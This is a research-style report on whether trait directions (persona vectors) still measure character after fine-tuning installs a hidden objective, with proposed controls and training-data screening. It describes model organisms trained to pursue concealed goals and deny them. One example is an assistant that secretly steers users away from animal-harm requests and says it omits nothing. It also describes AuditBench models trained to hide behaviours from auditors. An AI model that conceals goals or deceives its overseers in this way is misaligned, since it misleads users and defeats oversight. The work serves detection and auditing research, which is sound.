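# Stability of trait directions in language models after fine-tuning that installs a hidden objective

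## What a trait direction is and why a hidden objective might break it

A trait direction, or persona vector, is a line in a language model's internal activations along which a character trait such as malice or sycophancy varies. Researchers compute the direction from those activations, and can then use it to measure how strongly the trait is present while the model produces text, or to strengthen or weaken the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and one of its main uses is tracking how fine-tuning changes a model's character.

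A trait direction extracted from a model before fine-tuning measures the trait in the fine-tuned model only if the direction still corresponds to that trait. This matters most when fine-tuning has given the model a hidden objective, a goal that the model does not disclose or denies when asked, because the model's own answers then can't be used to check the measurement. No published study appears to have compared trait directions extracted before and after implanting such a goal. The available evidence comes partly from ordinary fine-tuning and partly from models with hidden goals that researchers examined with other tools.

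### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer of the network takes in that list, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running list is called the residual stream. In Gemma 2-2B-it, the small Google model that Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, the stream has 2,304 numbers per token and runs through 26 layers.

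The list is a point in a space with 2,304 axes, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The linear representation hypothesis is that high-level concepts correspond to such arrows. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea to word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Trait directions apply the same arithmetic to character traits.

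A model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) sets out the usual explanation, which is that concepts lie along almost perpendicular directions and interfere with each other slightly. A measurement along one trait's direction therefore picks up traces of other traits. The paper stresses that this is still a hypothesis and that some features do not fit on a single line.

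Trait directions exist in both base models and chat models. A base model has learned only to predict text. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then went on to other subjects, including a convention on plant varieties. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by post-training, which is largely further training on dialogues between a user and an assistant. Given the same words, a chat model would name Bush and stop. A chat model also follows a system prompt, which is an instruction placed above the conversation, and the standard recipe for extracting a trait direction relies on this ability.

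### Extracting a direction

The method starts with a trait's name and a short description. A separate, strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The target model then answers the same questions under both. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, for 100 answers per trait. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The evil answer is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet.

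Some answers fail to show the trait, and some are gibberish. A judge model scores each one from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard those that fall short on either. For each remaining answer they record the residual stream at one chosen layer and average it over the tokens of the answer, so that every answer becomes a single vector. Then they average within each group and subtract:

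v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the set of vectors for answers that show the trait, and h⁻ is the set for answers that show its opposite. The subtraction cancels whatever the groups share, such as the topic of the questions or the language of the replies, but it does not cancel other systematic differences. If the evil answers are also shorter and blunter, v is partly a direction for short, blunt answers. Researchers usually repeat the calculation at several layers and, as Lambert describes, keep the layer where the direction has the strongest effect on behaviour.

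Base models are not trained to follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead gave them a description of a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and rephrased each question as a hypothetical about Alex.

The recipe can fail if the model will not produce the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, ran it for 53 traits on two open-weight models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the positive examples whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt. That left the h⁺ group empty, so the direction could not be computed. A similar problem could arise in a model with a hidden objective, because training in concealment may also make it reluctant to act out a trait on request. A fresh extraction would then rely on poor examples.

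### Projection and steering

The projection of an activation h onto a direction v measures how far h lies along v. It is the dot product of h with v scaled to length one, p = h · v / |v|.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and average (4, 5) for evil answers and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The trait direction v is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit-length version is (0.6, 0.8). The evil average projects to 6.4 and the harmless average to 1.4. A new activation at (2, 1) projects to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, close to the harmless end. Real monitoring uses the same calculation in thousands of dimensions. Lambert describes taking the projection at the last token of the prompt, where it predicts how strongly the trait will show in the answer before the model starts writing it.

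Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text:

h ← h + αv

In the example, α = 0.5 moves the activation from (2, 1) to (3.5, 3) and raises its projection from 2.0 to 4.5. With α = 1 the projection reaches 7.0, higher than that of the average evil answer. A negative α suppresses the trait. In Lambert's account of steering towards evil, the model gives slightly less ethical advice at α = 0.5, suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5, and produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5.

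Comparing models complicates the choice of α. If fine-tuning makes the activations longer overall, the same α pushes them proportionally less, and a direction can look weaker even though it hasn't changed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the push to the average activation length μ of each model they steered. The added vector is c · μ · v / |v|, where c is the size of the push as a fraction of that average length.

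### Fine-tuning and hidden objectives

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and the dimension they share is the rank. A 5,000 by 5,000 matrix holds 25 million numbers, while a rank-64 addition to it holds 640,000. Removing the addition restores the original model, which makes before-and-after comparison convenient. A small addition can still have large effects on the activations, because each layer passes its altered output on to the next. A rank of 64 is more than enough to move a single direction.

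Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, fine-tuned a model to have a goal and deny having one. They wrote a system prompt for an assistant that treats reducing animal suffering as a core objective and hides this, on the grounds that users would stop using it if they found out. When a user asks for a foie gras recipe, the assistant offers a different dish, and when a user asks for trophy hunting tips, it talks about wildlife photography without mentioning the switch. If asked whether it is leaving anything out, it says no.

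To move this behaviour from the prompt into the weights, the researchers had Claude 4.7 Opus generate about 2,000 questions, some to elicit the behaviour and others to show where it should stop. They mixed in ordinary trivia questions so that the model would otherwise behave normally. The original model answered all the questions with the system prompt, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the answers. The researchers then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the corrected answers alone.

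The result is a model organism, a model to which researchers deliberately give a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reuses seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and lists them as rank-128 LoRA additions to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection for *AuditBench*, with 56 models and 14 different hidden behaviours. Many of these models at first revealed the behaviour when asked directly, so the team froze the rank-64 addition that held the behaviour, trained another to prevent the model from revealing it, and summed the two. In those models, the behaviour and its concealment came from separate changes to the weights.

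Some of these behaviours are goals only in a loose sense. Flattery, one of the AuditBench behaviours, is closer to a habit. Cooney and colleagues also warn that a fine-tuned model may have learned its denials as a reflex, with nothing inside it that contradicts them. They checked for a contradiction in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and found that their model organisms state the hidden behaviour openly there. A model organism that hasn't been checked this way is weak evidence about trait directions either way, because a reflex may leave little in the activations for a direction to detect.

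### What "still valid" can mean

The claim that an old direction is still valid after fine-tuning can mean any of these:

- Agreement: extracting the direction afresh from the fine-tuned model gives the same direction, or nearly.
- Reading: the frozen direction, computed on the original model and applied unchanged, still separates answers that show the trait from answers that do not.
- Causing: adding the frozen direction to the fine-tuned model's activations still changes its behaviour.

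*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) reports that the theory of linear representations is similarly divided among subspace structure, probing (reading a concept from the activations) and intervention. Theorists needed a formal framework to connect the three, and that connection may not hold after training.

A toy model with only two activation numbers, x and y, shows how some of these claims can hold while others fail. In the original model, answers with malice average (2, 0), answers without it average (0, 0), and the later layers produce an amount of malice equal to x. Fine-tuning then turns this model into one of three others, A, B or C. On the average answer of each kind, all three produce exactly as much malice as the original, so their ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal whether anything inside has changed. The table gives the cosine of the angle between the old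 direction and the re-extracted one, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Model | Mean with trait | Mean without | Malice equals | Cosine | Frozen projection, with / without | Malice added by one unit of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | x | 1 | 2 / 0 | 1 |
| A | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | y | 0.71 | 2 / 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | x + y | 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 |
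| C | (5, 0) | (3, 0) | x − 3 | 1 | 5 / 3 | 1 |

In model A, the frozen direction measures malice as well as before, but steering with it has no effect. In model B, steering works exactly as before, but a monitor that uses the frozen direction shows zero for every answer. Model C keeps its direction in all three senses, but an alarm threshold of 1, which was sensible for the original model, would now be triggered by every answer.

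Something like model A occurs in real networks. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma about real things and about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. A linear probe separated the two perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But a direction that detects the difference lay about 83 degrees from the direction that makes the model decline to answer (a cosine of 0.12). When they steered with a difference of means, which is how a trait direction is constructed, the model made up more answers. For another behaviour, whether the model wraps its output in code formatting, a single direction both detected and controlled the behaviour, and adding it removed the formatting on every query.

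Galeone and colleagues also found that two directions that each detect invented entities almost perfectly had a cosine similarity of only 0.11. A low cosine between a direction extracted before fine-tuning and one re-extracted afterwards therefore does not show that the old direction has stopped detecting the trait, because many different directions can detect the same thing. Their experiments involved no fine-tuning and studied behaviours related to knowledge and formatting, so the results apply to character traits only by analogy.

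Other work also shows that a direction can separate cases well but steer the model poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles conflicting instructions, such as to answer in JSON and to answer in plain text. The direction that separated the cases best scored only 0.156 when used for steering and caused refusals and repetition. A direction averaged from separate probes, one for each conflict, scored 0.530. Zeng and colleagues could not extract an evil direction from gpt-oss-20b, so the two models' directions could not be compared, but a direction from a fine-tuned variant steered the original model successfully. This report concerns the opposite transfer, from the original model to the fine-tuned one.

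Agreement is also hard to judge because it depends on what counts as the same direction. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If fine-tuning rotated the whole activation space and adjusted every layer to match, the model would compute just what it did before, but directions frozen before fine-tuning would generally point the wrong way. Such a complete rotation is unlikely because fine-tuning starts from the original weights, but a rotation limited to a few layers or concepts is harder to rule out.

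### Two expectations

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the main reason to think that old directions will survive. On this model, pretraining teaches the network a distribution over characters, and each later training example is evidence about which character the assistant is. Characters who would have given the trained answer gain weight, and the others lose it. If that is right, fine-tuning moves the assistant among characters the network could already represent, and the directions that describe character stay the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract trait directions within the first 0.22% of pretraining, which fits this account.

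Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of features, usually transfer well from a base model to its post-trained version. Emergent misalignment is the broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. OpenAI researchers found that the feature that most strongly controlled it in GPT-4o also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. For hidden objectives, the key prediction is that the network will represent an assistant's deception in much the same way as it represents deceptive people in its pretraining data. A direction for deceit taken from the original model should then still work, and should give a higher reading when the assistant deceives.

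This support is weaker than it looks because, as Marks and colleagues point out, features that post-training builds from scratch may be harder to interpret than inherited ones. If so, researchers mostly find inherited features because those are the ones their tools can detect. Some features exist only in post-trained models, though in one study they made up under 1% of the total.

The rival expectation is that the trait directions may well survive fine-tuning but fail to reveal the hidden objective, because it lies outside the assistant's character. Marks and colleagues give an example. Suppose a model has learned to simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be well informed in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to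 Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user is misled but no character is lying, since Bob really does not know. A dishonesty direction could then be unchanged by the training and still not detect that the user is being misled.

The animal-welfare assistant is a clearer example of the same difficulty. Many kind people share its goal, so there is no particular reason for it to score higher on malice. Dishonesty is the familiar trait most likely to reveal the hidden goal, if any does. But it is an open question whether the assistant's denials involve the same dishonesty that the original model represents when it writes a liar's lines.

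A high cosine similarity between the old and new trait directions can't show whether a hidden objective is part of the model's character or stored apart from it, because it is compatible with both. The model's projections along those directions are more informative. If the persona selection view covers hidden objectives, training one into a model should shift its projection along some trait direction, whereas a goal stored apart from character could change the model's behaviour without changing its projection along any of them. Lie detectors that use activations did much worse on Cooney and colleagues' model organisms than on models instructed to lie. That result fits a goal stored apart from character, but it would fit equally well if the directions had moved.

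## Choosing the fine-tuned models and the controls

A test of trait directions needs model organisms made by more than one method, as well as comparison models whose fine-tuning left out the hidden objective or the concealment. All fine-tuning changes a model's activations to some degree, and different methods of training in the same behaviour have different side effects, so comparing one organism with its original would not show which explanation is right.

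### Training a behaviour in

The most direct way to install a behaviour is to fine-tune on transcripts in which an assistant shows it. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues prompted a version of Claude to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with the chosen behaviour, and collected 3,000 conversations that displayed it. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations written by the same Claude model and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the assistant's side of all 6,000. Researchers also extract trait directions from the assistant's side of conversations, so this training directly affects the kind of text they will later measure. It also teaches the model Claude's tone and phrasing, so a direction could move simply because the model now writes more like Claude.

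The second AuditBench method trains the model on 40,000 generated documents instead of demonstrations. The documents describe fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The model learns a description of this character and acts on it when a system prompt identifies the model as PRISM-4. Extracting trait directions uses its own system prompts. Unless those prompts also include the line about PRISM-4, researchers may measure the model while its hidden behaviour is inactive.

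The behaviour also appears without its prompt. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that 15.2% of 18,584 completions from smaller, Qwen-based versions of these models mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, though none were sampled with a PRISM-4 prompt. In a sample of 300 of the completions that did, 41% followed prompts unrelated to AI.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this loss for each pair:

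L = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, π(y) is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss depends only on the difference between the terms for the two answers. If the answers differ only in the hidden behaviour, the effects of their shared style and topic largely cancel, as they also do when researchers subtract averages to get a trait direction.

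The drawback of DPO is that it can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers while making both less likely. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained medical models to choose aggressive treatment for young patients. With plain DPO, the models picked the biased answer in only 17% of test cases on average, partly because many of them repeated one word or stopped after a few words. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answer raised the figure to 63%.

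Distillation passes a behaviour from one model to another. A teacher that already has the behaviour answers a set of prompts, and a student without it trains on those answers rather than on the artificial data used to train the teacher. If the two models come from different families, their activation spaces differ, so the pre-fine-tuning trait direction has to come from the student's own starting checkpoint.

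Developers' models acquire their flaws during ordinary post-training, and researchers can imitate this by altering a small part of the post-training data. Comparing the resulting model with the last checkpoint before post-training mixes the effect of the installed behaviour with the effect of post-training as a whole. A better reference is a sibling model that went through the same post-training with unaltered data.

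None of these methods teaches a model concealment unless the training data include it. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated system to provoke confessions, had a language model rewrite them so that they revealed nothing, and fine-tuned on the rewritten versions. They also tried Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which penalised the original confessions as well and produced models that confessed less. An auditing agent identified the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then fine-tuned on rewritten confessions, compared with 22.2% on models trained on transcripts and then with KTO. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, but some models may have shown them more strongly than others, which would also have made those models easier to catch.

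### The same behaviour from seven methods

To remove that uncertainty, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026) trained models by different methods until the models all showed the same behaviour about equally often. They used three harmless quirks: eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. The starting models were OLMo2-1B, whose training data are public, and Google's Gemma 3 1B.

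Six of the seven methods fine-tune a finished model using transcripts, synthetic documents or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh repeats OLMo's own DPO stage after altering or adding less than 2.5% of its roughly 378,000 preference pairs. These methods produced 61 models, including repeats with reordered data and a submarine family with regenerated data. The team then distilled 96 students from these models and some prompted ones, always pairing a teacher from one model family with a student from the other.

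The team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data so that the different versions of each quirk would be similarly strong. On 435 held-out prompts, every version came within 6 percentage points of the one trained in OLMo's own DPO stage, except the two OLMo cake models trained on synthetic documents. Those stated a false fact in 24.4% and 23.4% of answers, compared with 30.6% for the DPO version. The team left the submarine models trained on synthetic documents out of the main results because an investigator could often guess the quirk from their ordinary output. Strength was matched only within each quirk. Submarines appeared in roughly three quarters of answers to military prompts, while the preference for Italian food appeared in only about one in eight answers about food.

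The researchers then tried to discover each quirk with four tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.
- Activation steering, in this study, adds the average activation difference between the fine-tuned model and a reference model, and an investigator looks for oddities in the resulting text.
- The logit lens turns activations into words by passing them straight to the model's output layer.
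- The Jacobian lens does the same with a correction for how representations change between layers.

Results varied widely with the training method. In the OLMo submarine family, the logit lens at the last layer gave relevant words a probability of 0.687 for the model trained on transcripts alone and 0.034 for the model trained in OLMo's own DPO stage. The second model nevertheless mentioned submarines slightly more often (80.5% of answers, against 75.2% for the first).

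That last method usually gave the lowest or second-lowest scores with activation oracles and steering. Otherwise, the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the starting model. Unrelated data had no consistent effect, although the researchers had expected it to make quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Distillation had a larger effect. Oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in students of those models, or 5.6% where the teacher had learned the quirk through DPO.

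Random variation in training mattered less. Szablewski and colleagues trained each OLMo cake model three times, with the data in a different order each time, and the scores within each set of three were mostly close. But the tools were generally poor at detecting the cake quirk, so the scores had little room to differ.

These results apply to trait directions only by analogy, because the four tools look for the content of a quirk, none of the quirks is a goal, and nobody trained the models to deny them. Even so, a study that used a single training method could easily mistake a property of the method for a property of hidden objectives. Training that leaves strong traces in the activations may exaggerate how far trait directions move, while training that leaves faint traces may make the directions look more stable than they would be in a model with a deeply rooted goal. It would be sensible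 to include models from both kinds of training, for example one trained on documents and a student distilled from a DPO teacher.

### Checking that an organism is sound

Wang and colleagues argue that a model organism should show the intended behaviour reliably, keep the abilities of the original model, and respond naturally to ordinary prompts. They measure the behaviour on prompts that contain the trigger and on matched prompts without it. The matched prompts are needed because a model that recommends aggressive treatment for young patients may recommend it for every patient, in which case it hasn't learned a bias specific to the young. In their medical experiments, only 163 of 603 candidate models passed both checks. Models with hidden objectives need the same checks, since we can't learn much about concealment from a model that never learned its objective or that shows it on every prompt.

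Their measure of natural activations is the most relevant one here, because narrow fine-tuning often leaves easily read traces even on unrelated text. They run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages from the web and average the activation difference at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. Another tool, Patchscopes, decodes each average into 20 candidate words. A judge model then counts how many of the 100 words relate to the purpose of the fine-tuning:

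d = related words / all decoded words

A perfectly natural organism scores 0. Wang and colleagues applied the measure to 19 of the OLMo models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained. Of the two cake models trained on synthetic documents, the one with unrelated data mixed in scored 25.2% and the one without scored 22.5%. Their decoded words included "Cooking" and "recipe". No other model scored above 6%, and most were at or near zero. The medical models averaged about 1% or less under every training method.

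A stability test requires a low score, but a low score isn't enough. The judge looks for words about the fine-tuning topic, so it could miss a shift towards malice in a model trained to talk about cakes. It could also miss the constant offset in the toy example, where model C kept its trait direction but every reading rose by 3. Researchers could catch such an offset by taking the same average difference on ordinary text and projecting it onto each trait direction.

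Lost abilities can also distort the result. Wang and colleagues took 80 released models that hide a rule for recommending cars, all trained by ordinary fine-tuning, and retrained each rule with DPO. The released models scored 85.7% of the original model's level on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. The DPO versions recovered much of the loss on both. Among the 19 OLMo models, those that kept more general knowledge were also easier to read with the logit lens (a rank correlation of 0.76), mainly because the DPO models did better on both. A trait probe is also a simple linear reading of activations, so if it fails on a damaged model, the damage may be the cause.

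Arcadia Alignment tested released model organisms from three collections, including AuditBench and a set with emergent misalignment, and found that nearly all had less coherent preferences than the models they came from. Many also followed instructions less well. One AuditBench model based on Qwen used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

In the comments, one of AuditBench's developers said the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a new chat format, and had based its main results on the Llama models. Another commenter thought most of the evidence was weak, since a model trained to be poetic or flattering should follow precise instructions less well. That is a fair defence of the models for many purposes, but not for testing trait directions, which relies on the model following a system prompt that asks for the trait. If the fine-tuned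 model follows that prompt less well, the two groups of answers become more similar and the re-extracted direction becomes noisier, whether or not the old direction is still valid.

Adding ordinary chat data is a common remedy for narrow training, but it has a cost. In all six of Wang and colleagues' comparisons on the medical models, it made the models' reasoning easier to tell apart from the original's. About 11% of the reasoning traces from DPO models trained with one chat dataset used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original. To find the cause, the researchers trained models on the chat data alone and saw a similar loss, so the chat data were to blame and not the medical bias. The remedy they prefer is to move the weights part of the way back:

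W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁

The strength of the fine-tuning can be varied by setting the weights to W₀ + q(W₁ − W₀), where W₀ holds the original weights and W₁ the fine-tuned ones. With LoRA, this only requires multiplying the LoRA update by q. In one of the medical models, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at full strength (q = 1), while accuracy on other medical questions recovered as q fell. Varying q also produces a series of models between the original and the fine-tuned model, so researchers can see whether a trait direction changes gradually or abruptly as the behaviour appears.

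### The controls

No published study has combined the controls described here. The design is original to this report, though several parts have precedents in the work above.

The easiest control is to extract the direction from the unchanged model a second time, with freshly sampled answers. If the true direction has length 10 and single answers typically lie 40 from their group's average, then with 100 answers in each group the squared sampling error is 40²/100 + 40²/100 = 32. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors of two extractions are almost at right angles to each other and to the true direction, so the expected cosine between the extractions is about 10²/(10² + 32) = 0.76. A cosine of 0.76 between the directions from the original and fine-tuned models would then not be evidence of change. With 1,000 answers per group, the expected cosine rises to 0.97.

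A harmless fine-tune shows how much any further training moves the directions. It should use the same method, number of examples and learning rate as the organism, and its text should come from the same source. AuditBench's 3,000 ordinary conversations would be a good start, since Claude wrote both those and the organism's training text. Researchers should also compare the size of the weight change, because the same number of examples can change the weights by different amounts. For example, if the original model writes its own harmless training answers, it has almost nothing to learn from them, and its weights may hardly move however long the training lasts.

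Training the same goal without the concealment separates the effect of hiding the goal from the effect of having it. AuditBench nearly provides this control, because researchers can remove the addition that conceals the behaviour and keep the one that produces it. But the data for the concealing addition also contained further demonstrations of the behaviour, so removing it may weaken the behaviour too. For a cleaner control, researchers could train that addition on the original confessions instead of the rewritten ones, changing only the admissions while keeping the prompts and the amount of training the same. For the animal-welfare assistant, they could delete the instruction to hide the goal from the system prompt and generate the training answers again.

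We can check whether the test detects changes at all by running it on a model whose fine-tuning produced a bad character. Models with emergent misalignment are the obvious candidates. If the malice direction found before fine-tuning gives no higher reading on a model that now gives malicious answers, an unchanged reading on the concealed-goal model means little. Given Arcadia Alignment's findings, these models need the same checks for lost abilities as the concealed-goal model.

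Each of these models also needs several training runs with different random seeds, which change the order of the data and the starting values of a LoRA adapter. Wang and colleagues used three seeds for every setting. Three is a bare minimum for comparing two kinds of model. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so one time in 20, chance alone would make every concealed-goal model score lower than every open one. With five runs of each, that would happen one time in 252.

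Researchers can also make a comparison without training by giving the original model the hidden objective in its system prompt and reading its activations while it pursues and denies the goal. Because the weights have not changed, the original trait direction is intact, and the readings show where the activations fall along it when the model has the goal. Szablewski and colleagues built prompted versions of their quirks and found that the quirks also appeared in up to 12.5% of unrelated answers. Researchers should therefore take readings only from prompts where the behaviour is supposed to appear.

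| Comparison | What differs | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, extracted twice | The sampled answers | Noise in the extraction |
| Original and harmless fine-tune | Further training | The effect of fine-tuning in general |
| Harmless fine-tune and openly declared goal | The goal | The effect of having the goal |
| Openly declared and concealed goal | Whether the model admits the goal | The effect of concealment |
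| Harmless fine-tune and bad character | The assistant's character | Whether the test can detect a real change |
| Same model type, different seeds | Chance in training | Variation between runs |
| Same concealed goal, different methods | The training method | Side effects of the method |
| Original with the goal in its prompt and concealed-goal model | Whether the goal is in the prompt or the weights | The effect of training the goal in |

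The two models in each comparison must show the relevant behaviour equally often, unless they are meant to differ in that behaviour. Matching behaviour can conflict with matching the amount of training. To get OLMo to mention submarines at a similar rate, Szablewski and colleagues needed 368 examples with DPO alone but 3,040 with transcripts and unrelated data. The harmless fine-tune therefore has to match one particular organism, and an organism made by another method needs its own harmless fine-tune.

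At small scale, it is practical to train the full set of models. Fine-tuning one of the finished 1B models took Szablewski and colleagues about half an hour on a single GPU, whereas repeating OLMo's DPO stage took about four hours on four GPUs. For a much larger model, the two versions to keep are the one with a concealed goal and the one with an openly declared goal, with several seeds of each, because they differ only in concealment. The bad-character model becomes essential if those two show no difference, because only then does the result depend on the test being sensitive enough to detect one.

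## Screening the training data for trait shifts before fine-tuning

Researchers can screen fine-tuning data for trait shifts before training by running it through the original model and measuring how far its activations project along each trait direction. This screen doesn't depend on whether a direction survives fine-tuning, because the direction comes from the same model that processes the data. It assumes that training on text that projects far along a trait direction will push the model the same way. If that holds, the score of each dataset in the study, from the harmless control to the concealed goal, predicts how the corresponding model's projections will change.

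### The projection difference

Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed projecting training data onto trait directions to flag suspicious datasets. The projection difference compares each training answer with the answer the original model gives to the same prompt:

ΔP = (1/N) Σᵢ [ a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, ŷᵢ) ] · v / |v|

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the training answer, ŷᵢ is the original model's own answer, v is the trait direction and N is the number of examples. The term a(x, y) is the residual stream at the chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer y. The calculation has four steps:

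1. Sample an answer from the original model for each training prompt.
2. Run the original model over the prompt followed by the training answer, and average its activations over the answer.
3. Do the same with the prompt followed by the model's own answer.
4. Subtract the second average from the first, project the result onto the unit-length direction, and average over the dataset.

Suppose the unit-length direction for malice is (0.6, 0.8), and the model's activations average (3, 3) over a training answer and (2, 1) over the model's own answer to the same question. The difference is (1, 2), which projects to 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The training answer alone projects to 4.2, but the model's own answer already projects to 2.0. A question about poisons may raise the malice projection even when the answer is harmless, and the subtraction removes most of that effect.

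The same model has to process both answers, because the projection depends on the model as well as the text. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, applied nearly the same formula to replies from models they had fine-tuned to give advice. When the original model processed the replies, those from a model trained to imitate human Reddit replies had shifted 2.4 standard deviations towards impoliteness and 2.1 towards apathy. Replies from another fine-tuned model had shifted only 0.06 standard deviations along a direction for the default assistant character. When that fine-tuned model processed its own replies, the projection was about 0.63 standard deviations lower than when the original model processed the same text. A data screen can only predict the part of a shift that appears in the text. The rest comes from changes in how the fine-tuned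 model represents text, which can't be measured before fine-tuning.

### How well the scores predict misalignment

No published study appears to have re-tested the projection difference in exactly this form. The closest test is by Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*. They had models write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then rewrite them to be increasingly wrong, and sorted the results into five levels of wrongness. Although the answers contained nothing harmful, training on the mildest errors in mathematics led to misaligned answers on 4% of unrelated questions, and training on the worst errors led to over 60%.

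Scoring the training data with the original model identified the three traits that shifted most after fine-tuning, which were dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. In every domain, the scores for all three rose with the level of wrongness in the data. Within a domain, the median rank correlation between the dishonesty score and the level of wrongness was 0.80.

Comparisons between domains were much less reliable. Over all 20 datasets, the correlation with measured misalignment was 0.78 for machiavellianism and 0.55 for overconfidence, but only 0.05 for dishonesty. The domains started from different baselines, and the sports answers scored below average on dishonesty even when they were very wrong, so no single threshold could separate safe datasets from unsafe ones. However, these were plain projections. Subtracting the model's own answers would probably remove much of the difference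 in baselines, so the projection difference may do better across domains, but that needs testing.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which two datasets teach the same false fact but differ in how much they misalign the model. One such fact was that Remain won the UK's 2016 referendum on EU membership. To produce the "instructed" dataset, they told a model to give incorrect answers based on this claim and never acknowledge that it was false. For the "immersive" dataset, they described a world in which Remain had won and told the model that it knew this to be true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so both datasets contained only questions and confident answers, and they used the same training method for both.

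On one set of test questions, the instructed version misaligned the model more for all 12 facts, and on another set it did so for 11 of the 12. Content filters did not detect this risk. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25% of any false-fact dataset. GPT-4o, scoring answers for harm, flagged at most 1.25%, compared with 95.5% of a dataset of bad medical advice.

The team then screened the data for seven of the facts with eight trait directions. They ran the original Qwen3.6-27B over answers to 70 question templates that the two datasets shared, projected the activations onto each direction, and put the scores for each fact on a common scale. Both false datasets scored higher than matched true ones on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the screen did respond to falsehood. But it was poor at telling the two false datasets apart:

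| Trait | Instructed data compared with immersive data |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Clearly higher on all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard units |
| Dishonesty | Clearly higher on four facts |
| Manipulativeness | Clearly higher on three facts |
| Overconfidence, machiavellianism, hallucination | Close to no difference |
| Evil, callousness | Lower on three facts each |

Only the sycophancy direction separated the datasets on every fact, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues doubt that it was detecting the cause of the misalignment. The instructed answers came from a model told to assert a claim without qualification, which is already compliant, so the direction may only reflect how they wrote the prompt. They also warn that the screen measures only traits chosen in advance, so it can't flag a dataset that causes a failure nobody anticipated.

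Their explanation for the misalignment suggests why the screen struggled. The more strongly a probe still ranked the true statement above the false one a model had learned to assert, the more misaligned the model became. This conflict between belief and assertion depends on what the model believes after training. Two equally false datasets can leave a model with different beliefs, and running the original model on the text may not reveal the difference.

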